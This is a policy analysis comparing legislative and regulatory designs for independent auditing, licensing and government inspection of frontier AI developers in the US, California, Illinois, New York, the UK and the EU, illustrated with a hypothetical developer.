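| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents | None required |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; register with the government | Annual compliance audit |
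| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | All of the above | Compliance audit, plus ongoing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary on the bill, puts the top tier at roughly five companies.

The bill separates checking compliance from judging adequacy, and requires a licence only for judging adequacy. The compliance auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with experts in frontier model safety, but needs no government approval. The sponsors' June discussion draft, called the Great American AI Act, had given both tasks to licensed IVOs for every large developer. The July bill requires a licence in fewer cases, and keeps it for the work that takes the most judgement.

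A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs, under regulations due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would have developers correct problems, and how it would keep its methods up to date. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry as a whole. This independence test is stricter than that of SB 813, which concerns independence from the company being assessed.

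Whether IVOs are as flexible as promised could depend on how the regulations treat changes to the tests in their plans. An IVO must lose its licence if it departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work, but also if its methods become obsolete. If the regulations let a verifier change its tests under the updating procedure in its plan, it could respond quickly to a new model. If the Under Secretary had to approve each change, verifiers would be about as slow as the agency they are meant to improve on.

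Unlike SB 813, the bill sets an outcome, which it calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer reaches it if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so through conduct such as helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

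This test could permit considerable danger. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and should otherwise bring $20 billion of benefits. Its expected damage is $5 billion, so on a simple reading the developer passes. An IVO would also need to estimate the benefits, and a specialist in biological weapons has no particular skill at predicting how much a model will help the economy. Two competent IVOs could agree on the danger and still reach opposite conclusions because one expected larger benefits.

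### One developer under both regimes

An imaginary company in San Francisco, Larkspur, claims that its model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen. In this example, Congress has passed the July text and the licensing system is running.

Larkspur's first big model exceeds 10^26 operations, but over three years the company has earned only $30 million and spent $700 million on AI, so it counts only as a frontier developer. When it releases the model, it must publish its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much it used outsiders, but no outsider has to check the pathogen claim. If it learns of a critical safety incident, such as a theft of the model, it must tell the government within 72 hours.

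Sales then improve, and Larkspur's three-year totals reach $400 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending. As a large developer, it has 90 days to publish a framework, register and hire a compliance auditor. The auditor finds that Larkspur followed its framework, so the company passes, even though its test for biological risk was too easy.

A few years later, Larkspur passes $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. It now has 90 days to retain a licensed IVO, which assesses whether the framework itself is good enough. The IVO has biologists examine the test and concludes that Larkspur should replace it. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and Larkspur at the same time, so Larkspur cannot soften the findings before the government sees them. The IVO must report again at least every six months. Larkspur must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and must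 still undergo the yearly compliance audit.

SB 813 would let Larkspur hire a designated IVO at any stage of its growth but never require it to. If Larkspur hired one, the two would negotiate what the IVO could see, and SB 813 would not require either to publish the result. California's earlier law on frontier models would require Larkspur to publish a framework once it qualified as a large developer, but not to have an IVO judge whether the framework was adequate.

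The federal system would also be slow to start. A company already in the top tier when the bill passed would have a year to retain an IVO, starting from the day the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027 and the first such licence followed on 1 March 2028, the company could wait until March 2029 to retain its IVO, and the first report might not come until that September. Licensed verifiers may well adapt faster than an agency once they are working, but this timetable would do little to address fears like Amodei's about the next 6 to 12 months.

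### State law and the bill's prospects

The July text would also have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the laws the text was aimed at. States could still have protected children, regulated businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

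SB 813 would probably survive the July text because it imposes no obligation on developers. But the July text would block California from later requiring developers to hire the IVOs it had designated.

That part of the bill is already changing. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan, the lead Democratic sponsor, released an outline under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stand. The full text had not appeared by 29 November. Much would depend on how it defined "more protective". A state that required monthly reports from verifiers would plainly be asking for more, but it is less clear whether a state law requiring a different verifier with different methods would stand.

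LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and lists no later action as of early September. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to start again in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, having won majorities in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

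In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill's six sponsors, three from each party, gave different reasons for supporting it. Scott Franklin, a Republican, liked that it spares start-ups; Scott Peters, a Democrat, stressed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork"; and Suhas Subramanyam, also a Democrat, called it imperfect and a first step. Fathom welcomed the bill as the first federal blueprint for independent verification but said it wanted to keep refining the text.

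The limits on state law have caused the most trouble. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the June draft's three-year freeze on state AI laws. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a bill that stopped states from exceeding federal standards, and is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Licensed verification could therefore fail in Congress because even people who favour outside audits disagree about state law.

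### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Hadfield and Clark want competition between licensed verifiers to produce better methods, but a developer that can choose its verifier may pick a lenient one.

In theory, the government monitors results and revokes the licence of any verifier that approves unsafe models. This works best when bad results are frequent. If a private regulator approved unsafe self-driving cars, the crashes would show up in the statistics within months. AI catastrophes are expected to be very rare, so a careless verifier could have the same record as a careful one for years, and the government might not be able to tell them apart until a disaster happens.

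The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to reach an acceptable level of risk, even without an accident. It could keep the licence by showing that it had spotted the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out, which gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, which would expose a lenient verifier much sooner than an accident would.

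All of this depends on a capable licensing office. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the new official's many duties, which include writing the rules for frameworks and for verifiers, granting the licences, reviewing every incident report from developers, and adjusting the thresholds. The office would also need staff who understand the tests well enough to judge whether every element of an IVO's plan is adequate. It would need fewer such people than an agency that did all the testing itself, but the case for private verifiers began with the claim that government finds them hard to hire.

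Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill would protect a licensed IVO from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. There is a case for this, since no small nonprofit could insure against a billion-dollar disaster, and few would apply for a licence if they had to. But a verifier that was merely careless would risk only its licence and reputation.

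The risk is different in California, where a developer that dislikes scrutiny can choose not to hire an IVO and so has less need of a lenient one. But a developer that wants a flattering report to show customers may still look for a lenient IVO, and the state's designation would make the report more persuasive. The law requires the agency to state on its website that it does not endorse any AI system, though customers who see "state-designated" may never read that notice.

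### Would a few licensed firms protect the incumbents?

If only two or three bodies obtained licences, they could charge high fees and keep developers waiting. Established companies could withstand the fees and delays but newcomers might not, in which case a safety rule would shield the biggest developers from competition.

The FRONTIER Act's design addresses much of this. Only developers in the top tier, which are the incumbents, need a licensed IVO. A start-up could train a frontier model without hiring any outside checker, and would need only an unlicensed compliance auditor once it had spent $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million. The bill also does not require an IVO's approval for release, so a slow verifier could not by itself keep a product off the market.

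A challenger is most at risk just as it enters the top tier. When Larkspur crosses the threshold, it has 90 days to retain an IVO, but the existing ones may be fully occupied with its larger rivals. The bill delays the duty until the Under Secretary has licensed the first IVO with capacity for a client, but makes no similar allowance for a company that crosses the threshold later, when no IVO has capacity. Larkspur could face penalties of up to $1 million a day because of a shortage it did not cause. Pausing the deadline until a licensed IVO has capacity would fix this.

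Two other parts of the bill should help increase the supply of IVOs. An IVO could subcontract specialised work, such as the biological part of Larkspur's assessment, to an organisation too small to assess a whole company. The subcontractor would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest, qualifications and confidentiality, and the IVO would remain responsible for the report. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would also review the market every year. It would count the licensed IVOs, compare their capacity with demand, look for barriers to new entrants, and judge how independent the IVOs were of the AI industry. It could recommend changes to preserve that independence, but could not license IVOs itself.

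The small number of customers is harder to fix. About five companies would have to buy adequacy assessments, which might support only a handful of verifiers. A verifier with two clients could lose half its business by offending one of them, which would strengthen its incentive to be lenient. The Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke one of three licences, because the other two verifiers would have to take on the developers it served. Five customers may be too few for Hadfield and Clark's market to work, since there must be enough verifiers to give developers a real choice and to let the government close a bad one without halting the checks.

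## Registered auditors and a legal duty to be audited

Licensing limits the number of verifiers because an official must approve each one before it can start work. Under registration, almost anybody can become an AI auditor by adding their name and methods to a public list and following rules of conduct. Supporters want AI auditing to become a regulated profession like accountancy, with steady work because the law requires companies to be audited. No state has yet combined an auditor register with mandatory audits. California's AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813, regulates auditors but doesn't require audits. Illinois' SB 315, which became law two months earlier, requires audits but has no register of auditors.

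### The argument for a profession

In her statement in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, argues that financial audits make capital markets more transparent and less risky. She says independent audits can do something similar for AI by finding risks, checking that companies obey the law and building public trust. She wanted the bill to set minimum standards of transparency, competence and ethics for AI auditors.

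The committee illustrated the need with American Airlines' flight-booking program. In the 1980s the company extended the program to other airlines, and an audit found that it always listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that the airline had built the system to gain this advantage. A travel agent could not easily have told from the list of flights how the program had ordered it.

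There are also reasons to make such audits compulsory. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) points out that if every company has to meet the same minimum, none can gain an advantage by skimping on safety. Audits also leave records that help a court decide whether a company took reasonable care. Like supporters of licensing, the committee thinks the state has too few experts to do the audits itself.

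Among advocacy groups, Oakland Privacy argued that a registry would help companies that had never commissioned an audit to find an auditor. TechEquity Action wanted standard practices for a young field, and cited automated systems with error rates above 90 per cent that had affected people's access to unemployment benefits and health insurance. The Transparency Coalition has supported the bill since its first committee hearing, and Anthropic and Fathom supported it later.

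Supporters expect auditors to appear once the law creates work for them. The Assembly committee cites firms that audit hiring software, which it says exist largely because of a 2021 New York City law. It also cites a KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies, in which 80 per cent of business leaders expected outside review to become an integral part of ensuring ethical AI. The survey is weaker evidence than the existence of these firms, because KPMG sells audits.

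AB 1405 does not itself require AI audits, and California's attempts to do so have failed so far. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CIO Dive that she expects more required audits to follow and called the new framework a first step.

### Who must register, and what they disclose

Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 must be registered with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. The agency also designates IVOs.

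This definition is broader than the one in the 2025 draft, which AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) reproduces. The draft covered only audits required by state statute. No statute required any, so the draft would have regulated nothing until another law passed. The final text also covers voluntary audits. California already requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks. If Larkspur grew large enough for that law to apply and paid a firm to check whether it was following its framework, the firm would have to register.

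A laboratory that only measured how much Larkspur's model helps an amateur with a pathogen probably would not, because it would be studying the model rather than the company's controls. METR's position at Anthropic is less clear. METR evaluates models, but Anthropic also pledged that its embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, some of which are in the framework that the law requires it to follow. The agency can adopt regulations and may need to settle such cases.

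An auditor registers by giving the agency:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of itself and its services in up to 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which refers to any standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

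The agency publishes this information along with each auditor's registration number. An auditor can redact trade secrets from the procedure, and has 90 days to report any change that makes the published information materially wrong or incomplete.

Before passing the bill, legislators weakened the requirement for auditors to disclose their methods. The draft required enough detail for a third party to judge whether the auditor had followed widely recognised standards, and documents to support the auditor's claims. Under the final text, an auditor could name a standard and describe its reasoning without giving outsiders enough information to check either.

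### What the auditor must report

Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Each audit ends in a report that covers the audit's scope and objectives, the results and their supporting documents, and whether the company followed any internal safety standards within that scope. Where appropriate, the auditor also describes measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit complied with AB 1405, and keeps the supporting documents for at least ten years.

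The report must also explain the audit's limitations, including anything the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. If Larkspur refused to show its auditor the results of its biological tests, the auditor would have to disclose that in the report. This requirement was not in the 2025 draft, and it should make the reports more useful.

However, the auditor gives the report only to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Larkspur could therefore advertise that a registered auditor had examined its controls without disclosing the page about the missing test results.

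### Independence and confidentiality

An auditor may not take on a company if any financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count. An auditor also may not evaluate its own work, so a firm that designed Larkspur's monitoring system could not later audit that system.

An auditor also cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody may seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit. The draft had also banned individual auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that ban. Someone auditing Larkspur who hopes to work there can now apply the day after the audit ends, so they have some reason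 to make a good impression during it.

Legislators also removed the draft's section on confidentiality. It would have stopped auditors from disclosing a client's confidential information without written permission, except in listed circumstances such as a subpoena, an official inquiry from a regulator or a professional peer review. As passed, AB 1405 imposes no general duty of confidentiality, so developers will have to protect their secrets by contract. The deleted section would also have protected auditors by letting them answer a regulator's questions without asking the client first.

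A ban on knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report was also removed. Its removal probably matters less, since a dishonest auditor would still breach the duty to use impartial judgement.

Under AB 1405, an auditor may not stop its employees from reporting that it has broken the law, or retaliate against those who do. Employees with reasonable cause to believe it has done so can report it to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency's website. TechNet and other industry groups opposed this protection in 2025, arguing that state and federal law already protected whistleblowers and that overlapping rules would cause confusion. The new protection is narrow because it covers misconduct by the auditor, not the client. An employee who found that Larkspur was hiding a dangerous test result would have to rely on the existing state and federal laws.

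### Complaints, fees and accountants

Any individual can report a registered auditor for misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, and a violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the registry and referring the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, the agency must explain its reasons in writing and give the auditor a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

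The agency keeps misconduct reports for as long as the auditor is registered plus ten years, and shares them with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. It does not have to publish them. It also does not have to list the auditors it has removed, so a company searching the registry may not be able to tell an auditor that lost its registration from one that never registered. Supporters of a regulated profession usually want a public record of misconduct as well as of names and methods.

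Auditors pay an annual fee, which may not exceed the reasonable costs of running the scheme. Before the final amendments, the agency estimated these costs at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Fees that high could keep out small nonprofits, which make up most of today's specialists, though a Big Four accounting firm could easily afford them. The agency can set lower fees if the legislature pays the difference from general taxation.

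Licensed accountants and accounting firms must still register, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if their report covers the required subject matter and they follow their profession's standards. If the agency determines that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. CalMatters records the Board as an opponent of the bill, but the Senate's list of 25 August, the day of the final amendments, does not, so this arrangement may have resolved the Board's objections.

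The exemption avoids giving accountants two conflicting sets of rules, but it also covers any further standards of competence that the agency adopts for AI auditors. Accountants would still have a general duty to be competent under their profession's own rules.

### Registration and designation side by side

| | Registered auditor (AB 1405) | Designated IVO (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| How to enter | Supply information and pay an annual fee | Apply with evidence of expertise, independence and methods |
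| Who judges competence at entry | Nobody | The Government Operations Agency, against its own criteria |
| What the status is for | Mandatory for audits of the controls needed to comply with state law | Optional recognition of expertise in assessing AI risk |
| Later reporting to the state | Updates when published information changes | Annual report on standards, methods, governance and funding |
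| How an auditor can lose the status | The agency may investigate a complaint and remove the auditor after a chance to correct the problem | The agency suspends or ends the designation under procedures it has yet to write |
| Start | 1 January 2029 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Must a developer hire one? | No | No |

An auditor may need both registration and designation. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor and does not exempt it from registration, so an IVO that checked Larkspur's compliance with state law in 2029 would apparently have to register too. Registration would then be the minimum requirement for such work, and designation an extra qualification.

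### Illinois requires the audit

Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a guide to SB 315 by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit requirement to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Once Larkspur had earned $400 million over three years, the federal FRONTIER Act would have required it to hire a compliance auditor, but the Illinois act would not have.

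A company that qualifies must retain an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. The duty to publish and follow a frontier AI framework also starts on 1 January 2028. An auditor who began work that day would have almost no compliance to examine, so the first useful reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, review it yearly, release a transparency report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit does not have to cover them.

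This is a compliance audit, so the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. But the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If Larkspur announced that its model could not help an amateur make a pathogen, while knowing that its test was too easy to show this, the auditor would seem to have grounds to report a breach. The audit could therefore also involve checking the substance of safety claims.

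Illinois does not license or register auditors. The developer chooses one with "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that brings in such experts could qualify, an arrangement similar to the partnerships between accountants and evaluators that Homewood and colleagues suggest. The developer and auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

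The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

In a signed report, the auditor states whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviations, recommends improvements and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. The report also lists the people involved, any conflicts of interest, the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed.

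Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It can redact trade secrets, information protected by other laws, and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The duty to publish is a considerable advantage over AB 1405, under which a company can keep the whole report private.

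But the developer makes the redactions and sends the state only the redacted copy. The Act gives neither the state's emergency management agency nor the attorney general an express right to the full text. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company that has just passed the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Bad publicity may deter large companies more than the fine.

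### New York and the European Union

The 2026 version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which replaced the original text, requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. The Act does not require an audit, so a developer could comply by truthfully stating that no outsider took part.

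JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes an annual independent audit as part of the statute the governor first signed, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places the requirement only in the bill as introduced. This conflict no longer matters for developers, because the replacement repealed the earlier article in full.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation rather than an audit. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission in 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", in addition to doing their own testing. These evaluators don't need approval from a public body, but they must have expertise in the relevant risk, experience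 evaluating models and suitable information security, and must agree to protect any confidential business information they see.

The Code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model whose risks count as acceptable. The second is when it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

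The exception for a failed search addresses the kind of auditor shortage that could trap Larkspur under the FRONTIER Act. But it also gives a reluctant developer a reason to search half-heartedly or offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. Illinois has no such exception, so developers there must find an auditor however few there are.

### A listing without a test of skill

The main weakness of a registry is that it can make an auditor look competent when nobody has checked. Bauer-Kahan compares AI auditing with financial auditing, but California licenses its accountants, while an AI auditor only has to supply information and pay a fee to register. The Assembly committee counted it in the bill's favour that it "legitimizes the growing market of AI auditors", but that includes any bad auditors in the market.

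AB 1405 also requires auditors to display their registration numbers on all advertising for covered audits. As under SB 813, the agency must disclaim any endorsement on its website, but the advertisements need not. Registration can easily be mistaken for endorsement. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised California for taking a step "to designate AI auditors" and for helping to create a body of "qualified organizations", although AB 1405 does not designate auditors or require a check of their qualifications when they register.

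The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected more broadly that the field lacks comprehensive auditing standards, a framework for professional conduct and enough resources. It would prefer wider use of impact assessments, which a company can carry out itself. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill.

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which defended AB 1405, called the bill's "very basic requirements" a starting point and observed that AI auditors had faced little or no American regulation. The Assembly committee added that developers who test their own systems are just as unregulated. With a registry, customers can at least find out who an auditor is and what standards it claims to follow, and they can file complaints. A registry also partly answers the Business Software Alliance's objection by providing the missing framework for professional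 conduct.

This reply justifies having a registry, but it doesn't show that registered auditors will be competent. AB 1405 requires an auditor's team to have the necessary knowledge and skills between them, but the agency can investigate only after receiving a complaint, and few people are in a position to make one. A company that received a flattering report has no reason to object to it, and outsiders may never see it, so complaints would have to come mainly from the auditor's own employees. Requiring companies to publish their reports, as Illinois does, would allow rival auditors and researchers to notice poor work.

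Another remedy is to vet auditors before they start. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose minimum criteria at first, such as a record of adversarial testing and strong internal security, and formal accreditation later. Their model is Germany's TÜV, a system of independent safety inspection. It began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

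The British government considered similar options in its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025. It could support certifying individual practitioners, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them. It favoured starting with individuals, because accreditors need settled standards to check a firm against, and AI standards are still developing. A professional scheme can begin with ethics and general skills and add specialised requirements as methods mature. The government therefore planned to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as groundwork for a later certification or registration scheme.

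California could combine this approach with its registry without passing another law. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt additional standards of competence, so it could require auditors to hold a recognised professional certificate once a good one exists. Licensed accountants could still audit AI without the certificate unless the legislature changed their exemption.

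## Government inspectors, and what resident inspection has shown

Embedding, licensing and registration all leave the checking to private organisations. In the fourth design, government employees inspect the developers, as they do American nuclear plants and large banks. Governments already test AI models, but so far mostly with the developers' consent.

### The case for public inspection

If a private auditor asks for the results of Larkspur's biological tests, Larkspur can refuse unless a contract or law requires it to share them. An inspector with legal powers could demand the results and penalise the company for withholding them. Such powers matter most for developers that would never sign an agreement like Anthropic's with METR.

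Government inspectors can also use secret information. To judge whether a model's answer would really help someone make a weapon, a tester may need to know what has hindered earlier attempts, and governments do not share that information with most private evaluators.

An agency doesn't need Larkspur as a client either. A private evaluator may soften a finding in the hope of being invited back, but a government inspector returns whether or not the company wants it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges fees to the plants it inspects, but the plants can't switch to a more lenient regulator.

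Another argument for government inspectors is democratic, since anyone who judges a safety framework adequate is partly deciding how much danger the public should live with. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that such decisions must ultimately rest with the government, which answers to Parliament.

The main advocate of government review in Congress is Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat on the House intelligence committee. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He also considers voluntary review too weak. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he accepted that responsible companies had cooperated with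 the government over dangerous models, but said the country could not rely on every company to do so.

On 10 November 2026 he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before release, and again before deploying any substantially modified version. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

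Suppose Larkspur submitted a model to the NSA. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate it and could take 30 more. If it recommended a stronger filter on biological questions, Larkspur would generally have to add the filter before release. But if the NSA missed its deadline, Larkspur could release the model anyway.

This default protects developers from a slow agency. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, warns that a shortage of licensed verifiers could become a bottleneck, and a single agency could be an even tighter one. But an understaffed NSA could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. The review also comes late, so the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, would do little about models that a developer is still training or testing, like those behind the Hugging Face break-in.

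The bill has almost no time left in this Congress, though Gottheimer could reintroduce it in the next. Senators have considered similar powers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

### What the government institutes do now

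The UK's AI Security Institute has been testing frontier models before release for longer than most private evaluators have had access to models inside companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute also writes evaluation software that other governments' institutes and independent evaluators use. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says the government wants its own scientists to understand AI systems as they evolve rather than after the fact.

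The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does similar work. It reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the centre in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

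The centre can test models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. If Larkspur's ordinary model refuses a question about pathogens, a tester can't easily tell whether it is able to answer. Without the safeguards, the tester can find out what information the model can provide, which is also what someone who stole it could get.

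Even this testing depends partly on private companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a benchmark that the centre developed with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. The benchmark's 600 questions cover chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they answered most of the questions even when they identified the possible danger. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, argues that governments need their own unpublished tests because models learn the answers to widely distributed ones.

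Neither institute can compel developers to provide models, and the British one recently lost access to some after the White House asked American developers in September to withhold new models until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls the institute the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating powerful models, so money alone evidently does not secure access. By October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Narayan said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country using somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

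A House of Commons committee has proposed a new regulator that could order independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The institute would supply technical evidence but remain separate from the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had also argued for keeping it out of regulation, to protect its standing as a trusted technical body. Developers may well speak more frankly to scientists who can't fine them, but a separate regulator would have to decide how much of what they say should be passed on to it.

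The White House has set up a second American process, centred on the NSA. Under Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may volunteer models for up to 30 days of government access before sharing them with other trusted partners. The NSA's director helps write the classified tests of cyber capability and then decides which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that if the agency both sets the standard and judges models against it, nobody outside can catch its errors. It suggests adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already work on classified projects and take no money from the developers. Government officials would still make the final decision.

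CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had also not published the testing framework for the voluntary process by mid-September, although it finalised the framework in August. The public could therefore know less about a government review than about METR's work at Anthropic.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has legal powers that the American and British institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents do not contain enough information to assess compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

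To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

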